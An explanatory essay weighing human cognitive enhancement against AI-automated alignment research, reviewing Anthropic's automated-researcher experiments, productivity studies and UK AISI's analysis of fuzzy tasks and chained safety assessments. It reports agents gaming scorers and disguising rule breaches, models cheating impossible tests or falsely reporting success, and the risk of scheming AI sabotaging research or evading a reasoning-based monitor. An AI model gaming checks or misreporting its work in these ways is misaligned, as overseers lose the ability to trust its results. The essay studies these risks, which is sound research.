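# Human cognitive enhancement as a complement to AI-automated alignment research

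## What is being proposed, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, while people set its goals and judge its results. Some writers on AI safety propose cognitive enhancement for those people, meaning any change to a person's brain, or to its connections with machines, that improves the ability to think, learn or judge. Candidate methods include drugs, brain stimulation, implants, genetic changes and the emulation of human brains on computers. These writers hope to have more capable people doing this work before the arrival of transformative AI, which could do most of the cognitive work that people do, including AI research.

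The underlying problem is supervision. Developers commonly train a language model by asking people to rate its answers and then adjusting the model towards the answers they prefer. This method's weak point, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, is that it assumes people can judge the answers accurately. Raters who cannot find all the flaws in a large codebase cannot reliably reward a model for avoiding them, and the model may learn to tell raters what they want to hear. Research on scalable oversight seeks ways for people, often with AI help, to supervise AI whose work they could not judge unaided. In one of OpenAI's early tests, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model supplied critical comments.

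### Handing the research to AI

Leike, Schulman and Wu thought it would probably be very difficult to find an alignment method that keeps working however capable AI becomes. They proposed the more modest goal of building an AI system that makes alignment progress faster and better than people can. Researchers would gradually move from producing ideas to reviewing the system's ideas, which Leike and his colleagues expected to be substantially easier. They also acknowledged that the plan could fail because the least capable model that could help might already be too dangerous to use without proper alignment.

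Such a system is usually called an automated alignment researcher (AAR). It is an AI agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and improves on the results with little human help. *Alignment is not solved* (2026), which Leike wrote after moving to Anthropic, describes the AAR as "in sight". By then, Anthropic's Claude models were writing almost all of the company's research code. Anthropic has since reported that agents' methods for reducing failures such as deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

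Those agents had benchmark scores to improve. Much of alignment research has no such score and is a fuzzy task, meaning it lacks clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Leike counts automated alignment research among these hard fuzzy tasks, and reports little progress on them even though his team's oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. He does not think this rules out automation, because researchers can already measure progress in many parts of the field. Elsewhere, he thinks an AAR could try many ideas, discard most, and repeat the interesting experiments until people have reason to believe the results.

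### The argument for abler people

The case for enhancement starts from the possibility that this will not be enough. It rests on four premises.

1. Alignment may need insight or judgement that today's researchers lack.
2. If AI supplies that insight or judgement, people need good grounds for trusting the AI.
3. Abler people could supply what is missing, or check the AI that supplies it.
4. Enhancement could produce such people in time.

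Recent results give some reason to doubt that alignment is too hard for today's researchers. Leike describes audits in which one AI agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another model scores the outcome. Claude models from September and November 2025 did much better on these audits than those from May 2025, and fairly simple additions to the training data reduced one worrying class of failure to essentially zero. But Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal Anthropic document, also rates most current language models as pretty well aligned. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is less positive, listing dishonesty, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) and vulnerability to deliberate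 attack as problems that nobody has fully solved. Good behaviour in models people can understand is only indirect evidence against the premise, which is mainly about AI whose work they cannot follow.

Almost everyone accepts that an AI doing alignment research must be trustworthy, but they disagree about whether people could tell if it was. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to raise a numerical score. Some resembles ordinary science, in which experiments and proofs expose mistakes. In conceptual research, people can do little except think about whether an argument is right, and humanity's record there is much weaker. Carlsmith hopes that large amounts of automated experimental work would produce better ways of checking conceptual work. He worries about scheming, in which an AI deliberately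 undermines its overseers in pursuit of power, perhaps by sabotaging research or holding back good ideas. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also examined a plan of this sort, in which agents do experimental alignment work, people confirm that the agents are not scheming, and the agents then build the safety case for each successive generation. The title of UK AISI's *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states its general view.

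There is no direct evidence that enhanced people would do better, because nobody has yet enhanced a researcher as much as the stronger proposals require. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from the history of science in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alchemists could not tell the difference between knowing how to make gold and merely feeling that they knew. Einstein, by contrast, reached general relativity from very little evidence. They suggest that people a step or two beyond Einstein might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they will not. This is a conjecture about how intelligence affects self-knowledge, and the example of one physicist is weak evidence for it.

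In his essay, Carlsmith finds it hard to see how AI assistance could enable typical online crowdworkers to evaluate new research in string theory. If he is right, AI assistance cannot fully make up for an overseer's lack of competence. But much of what the crowdworkers lack is years of physics training, which they could get at a university.

The value of enhancement also depends on whether enhanced people would supply the insight or only check it. Leike reasons that if people can figure out how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), then a human-level automated researcher can too. In that case enhanced people would add little as a source of ideas, because many fast copies of an AAR would find the solution first. Their ideas would matter most if the problem were too hard both for people of present ability and for AARs of similar ability. Even then, Carlsmith notes,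 human-level AARs might help to build safe systems somewhat more capable than themselves, which could then solve the problem. For checking, better judgement would be useful however hard alignment turns out to be, because someone has to decide whether to trust the AAR in the first place.

Advocates of enhancement defend their premise about timing the least. A route's lead time is the number of years from now until it yields enhanced people, or emulations, doing useful alignment research. For a genetic change made to an embryo, that includes the years the child needs to grow up and learn the field. Yudkowsky and Soares say outright that enhancement is not a plan for surviving an AI breakthrough in 2028 or 2032, and they want governments to delay such a breakthrough.

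### Weak and strong enhancement

How much enhancement would be needed depends on how far short today's researchers fall. Weak enhancement gives a small gain within the normal human range, roughly less than one standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. On IQ tests, where the average is 100, one SD is 15 points. Strong enhancement makes many people at least as able as the rarest geniuses.

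Most IQ scores are near the average, so a shift of a few points greatly changes the number of people at the top. If IQ scores follow a bell curve, about 32 people in a million have an IQ of 160 or more, which is 4 SD above the average. A weak method that added half an SD to everyone would raise that number to about 230, because people who started at 152.5 would reach 160. A strong method that added 3 SD to everyone would raise it to about 159,000, because everyone who started at 115 or above would reach at least 160. Alignment researchers are a small group, however, and someone already in the job would gain only 7.5 points from the weak method.

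Clinical trials usually report smaller, narrower gains, expressed as an effect size, which is the difference between the treated and untreated groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. An effect size of about 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. An effect of 0.2 on a memory test does not establish a gain of three IQ points, because people can remember more words without reasoning better.

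### Who wants what

Yudkowsky and Soares want the AI companies shut down first. A large number of enhanced researchers would then have years or decades to work on alignment without racing anyone. The argument for preferring people to AI is that humans come "pre-aligned", with the same basic motives as the rest of us, though others dispute how much safer that makes them. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhancement to proceed slowly, with visibly altruistic people in a well-designed institution. They are very uncertain whether any of this would work, and present it as one of several options that deserve more investment. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* (If Anyone Builds It), they also suggest that even without solving alignment, abler people could design better treaties, and that faster progress in science and medicine would weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI.

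Tsvi Benson-Tilsen sets a more exact target in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), which calls for many people about 7 standard deviations (SD) above the mean in intelligence. He argues that safe AI requires solving philosophical problems that the present population cannot solve in the few decades available. By his figures, one person in a billion reaches 6 SD and one in a trillion reaches 7 SD, so there is only about a 1% chance that any of the roughly eight billion people alive is at 7 SD. That level would correspond to an IQ of 205, but the number describes rarity more than a test score, because there are too few such people to calibrate a test. He does not aim higher because further changes to the way humans come into being would add unnecessary risk. He has most confidence in genetic changes made before birth, and dismisses cognition-enhancing drugs,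 brain training and most brain-computer interfaces as too weak. His summary table compares the methods using numbers that he labels as made up.

Leike's plan does not include human enhancement. He observes that decisions based on research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time, so automating the engineering alone would multiply what the researchers can do. That observation can also support enhancing people as a complement to AARs, because if a few human judgements steer a much larger volume of automated work, each mistaken judgement does more harm.

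Carlsmith is among those who like the idea but doubt there is time for it. He supports cautious and ethical work on what he calls "enhanced human labor", including using AI to speed it up. But he fears that it would require a longer pause in AI development than the world is likely to manage, and he thinks it unwise to rely on one. Even enhanced biological brains remain slow, and nobody can copy them. The only form of enhancement he knows of that avoids these limits is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to think and behave as that brain would.

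### Where the idea came from

People wanted to raise human ability to solve urgent problems long before they worried about alignment. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, Douglas Engelbart set out to make people better at approaching, understanding and solving complex problems. He treated the trained person, together with tools, language and working methods, as one system to improve. His example was an architect who designs a building at a computer screen. He recommended taking the quickest gains first, beginning with aids for computer programmers, and using them to achieve the next. But he thought it unlikely that intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness. Someone who agrees would spend the money on better tools, which in 2026 include AI assistants.

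By the 2000s the discussion had moved to the brain itself. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, surveyed drugs, brain stimulation, genetic changes and implants alongside education and software. They defined an enhancement as something that improves a mental capacity without repairing a specific defect, but conceded that the line between enhancement and treatment is blurred. A person with a naturally poor memory may, even after enhancement, remember less than someone in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease. The definition also includes external aids, so an AI research assistant would count as a cognitive enhancement. Comparing human enhancement with AI-automated alignment research therefore requires a narrower definition, limited to brains and their connections with machines. Bostrom and Sandberg also warned that many of the methods were highly experimental or had small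 effects, and that the literature was a weak guide to the methods' eventual usefulness.

The link to alignment was explicit by January 2024. A footnote in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gives the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who work there, that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They think it should instead pursue enhancement, for example by uploading minds, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. In 2023, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technology, held a workshop chaired by Sandberg on whether coordinated effort could speed up brain emulation enough to matter for AI safety. A second workshop, in Berkeley in May 2024, brought together about sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders, including Benson-Tilsen and Carlsmith. *Foresight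 Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) records the participants' ballpark estimates of costs and timelines, on which they did not all agree.

### Three uses of neurotechnology

The workshop discussed three different ways brain technology might help with AI safety. One group considered making researchers more capable, either by editing genes or by using a brain-computer interface (BCI). A BCI records brain activity for a computer to decode, stimulates the brain from a computer, or does both. The group defined success as a significant improvement in general problem-solving ability. The four premises concern this use.

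"Merging" with AI has another purpose, which is to keep a place for humans alongside highly capable systems. Foresight's grants programme also funds BCIs that would let people compete, communicate or merge with such systems. A fast connection to an AI system would not necessarily make a person better at telling a sound alignment proposal from a bad one. Jan Kirchner, then at OpenAI, warned the workshop that people might face risks even with direct connections to AI.

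Brain research can also supply data or designs for AI without changing anyone's abilities. Andrew Payne of the research organisation E11 Bio proposed studying the neural circuits behind social instincts as a guide to building AI that shares them. Other participants wanted to train models on recordings of brain activity and behaviour, or to borrow theories of attention and empathy from neuroscience. The participants thought some of this work could be quick and cheap, and guessed that one programme on prosocial AI would take three years and $1 million. That estimate does not indicate how soon enhancement could make researchers more capable.

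Whole brain emulation can fall under more than one of these headings. A faithful emulation of a scientist could do research, and many copies of it could run at high speed. A cruder model might serve only as data. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith counts an emulation as enhanced human labour only if it keeps the motives of the person it copies. Otherwise, he classes it with other AI, and its users would have to establish that they can trust it.

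## How much alignment research can AI already do?

The more alignment research AI can do at the level of today's researchers, the less the field needs abler people as a source of ideas. AI can replace a researcher on a task, as an AAR does, or assist a researcher who stays in charge. Experimenters test replacement by giving agents and people the same problem and comparing the results. They test assistance by comparing people who have an AI system with people who have an older one or none. In 2026 Anthropic published two tests of replacement, both on alignment problems. The evidence on assistance comes mostly from studies of programmers.

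### April 2026: learning from a weaker teacher

The first experiment concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model labels the examples used to train a stronger one. Some of the labels are wrong, and the stronger model may learn the mistakes. Ideally, it would learn from what the weaker model gets right and end up outperforming it. Alignment researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are.

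Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models as teacher and student, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The team, which included Leike, scored each training method by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

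W is the weak teacher's score on the task. S is the strong model's score after it learns from the teacher's labels. C, the ceiling, is the strong model's score after it learns from correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, the strong model would score 64.6% at a PGR of 0.23 and 79.4% at a PGR of 0.97.

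Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that returned a PGR for the predictions it submitted. The researchers gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as reweighting training examples, and left the rest to the agent. After 800 agent-hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

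People could still understand the agents' methods. One method, which had a PGR of 0.78, first collected the strong model's own answer for each example before any training. It then compared those answers with the weak teacher's labels to estimate which labels were likely to be wrong, and corrected them. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail. Understanding and checking the agents' solutions also took them far less time than devising the solutions would have, which supports Leike's expectation that reviewing research is easier than producing it, at least for methods this simple.

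The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 exaggerates the agents' advantage over people. The two researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more hours to do it. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Some exploited weaknesses in the data or the scoring. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks and had to find and disqualify the results.

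A fairer test is whether the methods work on problems the agents had no chance to practise on. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports mixed results. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on a set of maths problems and 0.47 on a set of coding problems, which was still double the human baseline. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made performance on coding worse.

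The team also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's real training system. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, when others had passed 0.9. They suspect the gain was small because their way of getting the large model's opinion was too crude. One failed trial of a lower-scoring method is weak evidence about the others, but nobody had yet shown that a method found by the agents would improve a model people use.

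The researchers' vague starting directions improved the agents' results. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human score instead of more than four times. But agents given more detailed guidance, in the form of a fixed sequence of steps, did worse than agents that could run a small experiment first and change their plans.

### August 2026: reducing ten alignment failures

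Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested agents on a task closer to everyday safety work. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to train each of ten kinds of misbehaviour out of a small open model.

In each run, four agents first searched the literature and wrote a survey of earlier methods. Five AARs then worked in parallel. In each round, an AAR chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and wrote the code. A separate model checked that the code matched the paper and complied with the rules, which banned using test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The AAR then had about 30 minutes on one processor to train the target model, and a separate program scored the outcome. The AARs could read one another's results and build on them. A run ended when the scores stopped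 rising, or after 48 hours at most, and typically produced 150 to 220 methods.

The score resembles PGR. For each benchmark, it is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the new training closes. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined their scores using a geometric mean so that an AAR could not neglect any of them. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps would get 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 57%. They disqualified any method, whatever its score, that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

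| Failure | What the model does | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it has privately represented as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
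| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

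The agents improved every model, but for four of the ten failures they closed less than half the gap. For each failure, the researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents, and the top method beat the original model on all ten. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through hostile conversations of one, three or five turns, the retrained models did better on almost every failure at every length. The agents needed a variety of benchmarks, because methods they developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

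Most of these models were tiny by 2026 standards, and the largest in the main tests had 14 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues therefore had two more teams of twelve agents spend a week on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. These agents worked on all ten failures together and reduced them.

#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The experimenters then carried out each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

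The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. For deception, the size of the agents' lead depends heavily on the comparison. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best proposal.

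The contest also favoured the agents. Each human idea got one attempt, and its author could not see the result and revise it. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. For these reasons Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison of ability. They also acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have produced better ideas. The experiment does establish that an organisation with a good set of benchmarks can get better methods by running agents overnight than by asking an experienced specialist to think for a day.

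A second test measured whether people could help by choosing the agents' starting ideas. The agents performed about equally well in 30 runs that began from one of the human ideas and 30 in which they chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, although different starting directions had clearly helped the agents in April. The August agents ran on a newer model, had a literature survey and worked on different problems, so it is hard to say which change made human direction unnecessary.

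The agents still depended heavily on ideas that people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. In a single sycophancy run without the literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. So a day of new thinking from a specialist added nothing measurable to what the agents could get from the specialists' past papers. An enhanced researcher who could produce ideas unlike anything in the literature might add more, but neither experiment tested that.

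#### Costs and cheating

An AAR cost about $4 an hour, whereas Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour. The $4 covers only the use of Claude, so it is not comparable with April's $22, which includes the processors that trained the target models. At these rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would use about $130 worth of Claude, while eight hours of one researcher's time would cost $1,200.

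Agents sometimes tried to cheat. A monitoring model reviewed the records of 1,601 attempted methods, and Chen and colleagues excluded the 39 (2.4%) in which it confirmed cheating. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and a few had tried to disguise a breach of the rules. None of the methods the researchers reported for each failure was among those excluded. The monitor relied partly on agents' written reasoning, where they tended to be open about what they were doing, so it could miss cheating by agents that hid their intentions.

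#### A test on a commercial model

The August paper also examined whether agents can improve a model people use, a question the April work had left open. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri's audits, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic calculates that the agent's solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's own procedure.

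That is much better than the half-point gain in April, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise its score on the same kind of audit that the researchers then used to judge it. Anthropic's full training must address many problems besides these ten. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks. They present the experiment as a rehearsal for a future in which each model aligns a stronger successor, but the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that combines many capability tests.

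Both teams warn that success on problems with a score to raise may not extend to research that is harder to judge.

### How much of the research does AI lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's ordinary AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models and counts work that Claude led under human supervision.

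The increase is striking even if the ratings are rough. However, Anthropic uses its own models to judge how much of the work Claude does, and they could consistently overestimate it. Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure its share of the progress, since an agent might lead many small tasks while people make the few decisions that matter most. The estimate covers research and development in general, so Claude's share of alignment research could be higher or lower.

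METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, placed staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October, where they interviewed employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw signs that it might soon. METR nevertheless guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If both judgements are right, AI contributed mostly by helping people and taking over less important tasks, and had not yet replaced the researchers who do the most important work.

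Readers cannot check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. That check would have helped to show whether alignment research is getting its share of the AI labour. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

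### Tests of separate research skills

Some research skills are easier to test separately, such as reproducing other people's results. The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's findings using its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

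Choosing what to do next is closer to the judgement that people are supposed to supply. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher had. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These were single steps in projects a person had already chosen and begun, so the result is weak evidence of how well Claude would choose a project.

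Originality seems to vary a lot between models. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, the model used in the August experiment, mostly adjusted an existing solution, for example by shortening the training schedule. Claude Fable, a later Anthropic model, introduced new ideas. The August agents' reliance on published techniques may therefore be a limitation of Opus 4.8. But when Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judging model rated as novel, the Opus 4.8 agents produced more unusual ideas and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In Petri's audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

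Independent tests of whole jobs are less favourable to AI. The research group Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether AI can automate AI research and development, and Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* gives the early answer as "No". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong, another Epoch researcher, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. The six included the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both newer than any in Anthropic's two experiments. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An agent that beats specialists at raising a benchmark score can still fall short in a job that also requires working out what a colleague needs.

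### How much faster do people work with AI?

Even if AI cannot yet replace researchers, it may make them much more productive. The latest controlled measurement is a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November. METR gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast, needing about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Opus 4.6 ran the April experiment, and programmers were already using Fable 5 by early June, so the speedup roughly reflects a few months of improvement in models on a task with a clear score. The study does not show how either group would have compared with people who had no AI.

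That comparison has become hard to make. In early 2025 METR paid experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). A larger trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company had found the opposite. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) gives the average gain in that trial as 26%, mostly among junior staff. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

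Starting in August 2025, METR repeated its study with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that returning participants finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were dropping out. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

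People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value. There is good reason to discount these answers, because the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Survey respondents recalled AI making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when that trial was under way.

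Anthropic's staff may gain more than most. They merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) calculates that each researcher's effective output therefore more than doubled. The calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. Anthropic had claimed that its Mythos model made staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* offers a rough guess that AI progress as a whole would double in speed if staff worked about five times as fast, so a real fourfold gain should have sped up progress conspicuously.

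Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as output. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the literature on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, with a typical study using only five. They conclude that assistants can help, but no simple figure holds across settings. Gains tend to be smaller when studies measure finished products rather than effort. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites work by Demirer and colleagues, who found that AI tools increased the number of code changes by more than the number of projects or releases. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports the same pattern, with developers writing much more code but not releasing as much new software.

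In June 2026, US export controls shut off Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and programmers who had been using it went back to an older model, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard analysed the episode in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026). Losing the better model barely changed how much of the programmers' work their projects accepted, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026). Starting to use a coding agent in the first place had made a much larger difference.

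Hua's result is compatible with METR's 1.8-fold speed-up. METR's participants had one number to improve and nobody to wait for, while programmers on real projects need others to review and accept their code. A count of accepted changes also doesn't reflect any increase in their size or difficulty. The comparison suggests that better models will speed up experiments in alignment research more than they speed up conclusions, as long as a person has to check the work. That person can catch errors that automatic tests miss. *The Customer Is the Builder* mentions a physicist supervising a coding agent who found that one of its calculations was physically invalid, although it had passed all its numerical tests.

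## Where is human judgement still needed, and would abler people do it better?

How closely people have to check an AI's research depends on what else can verify it. For example, mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People still need to confirm that it proves the right theorem, but they don't have to follow the argument.

Nothing similar can certify that an AI system is safe to release. Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at UK AISI start from this difference. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, and fuzzy if it doesn't. People judge some fuzzy tasks very well. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because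 people's judgement misleads them. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

Later experiments corrected the mistake about the aether, but Bowkis and his colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on such correction, because an overoptimistic judgement could lead a company to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error. Researchers also cannot directly test the property they care about, since that would mean giving a powerful AI a real opportunity to do serious harm. They instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much those results reveal about the AI in question,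 and that judgement is itself a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

### How correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion

UK AISI considers a chain of AI agents, each doing alignment research on its successor. The agents and their human colleagues produce an overall safety assessment (OSA) for each successor, estimating the probability that it is scheming. A useful OSA must show that the risk is low and be calibrated, meaning that when such assessments put a risk at 5%, the bad outcome happens about 5% of the time. If the OSA is good enough, the successor joins the workforce that assesses the next agent, so an error in one assessment can undermine all the later ones.

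Bowkis and his colleagues worry about research that looks convincing but is wrong. It can be wrong because individual papers contain errors that nobody notices, or because people combine sound papers in the wrong way. They assume that the first agent is not scheming and so has no reason to sabotage the work. They also set aside cases where researchers fail to find a solution and know it.

The second problem arises because papers often share assumptions. Suppose agents write ten papers, each with some evidence that their successor is not scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of why language models behave as they do. To use invented numbers, say a reader starts out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the papers were independent, the reader could multiply the ratios. The odds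 against scheming would then be 2^10, or 1,024, to 1, so the probability of scheming would be about 0.1%. But suppose there was a 10% chance from the start that the theory was false, and that in this case a schemer would have produced the same ten results as a safe model. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, roughly ninety times as high, even though every paper reported its result correctly. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly change that figure.

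In the early stages of automation, people would still make most of the important judgements. They would set targets, decide how far results apply outside the laboratory, and assemble the OSA. Later, agents would invent their own measures of alignment and write the OSAs, and people would act more like a funding body reading reports from the researchers it supports. People would do less of the research, and most of their remaining work would be the kind of judgement that is hardest to check.

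### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

Research by people also contains undetected errors, but UK AISI gives five reasons to expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find. The human abilities needed to find them differ from one reason to the next.

**Optimisation for approval.** Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Further training could leave only subtle errors, but many are still crude. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts in a similar test by OpenAI.

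In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice errors in work that looks successful. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but had a defect that broke one of the requirements. Although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

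Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Better-calibrated reviewers would know better when to look again, but participants were generally almost as confident after missing a defect as after fixing one, and seeing their results halfway through did not noticeably change this.

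Even a small gain in skill or calibration would therefore be useful, but the benefit might not last. If developers trained new models on the better reviewers' judgements, the remaining errors would be the ones those reviewers missed.

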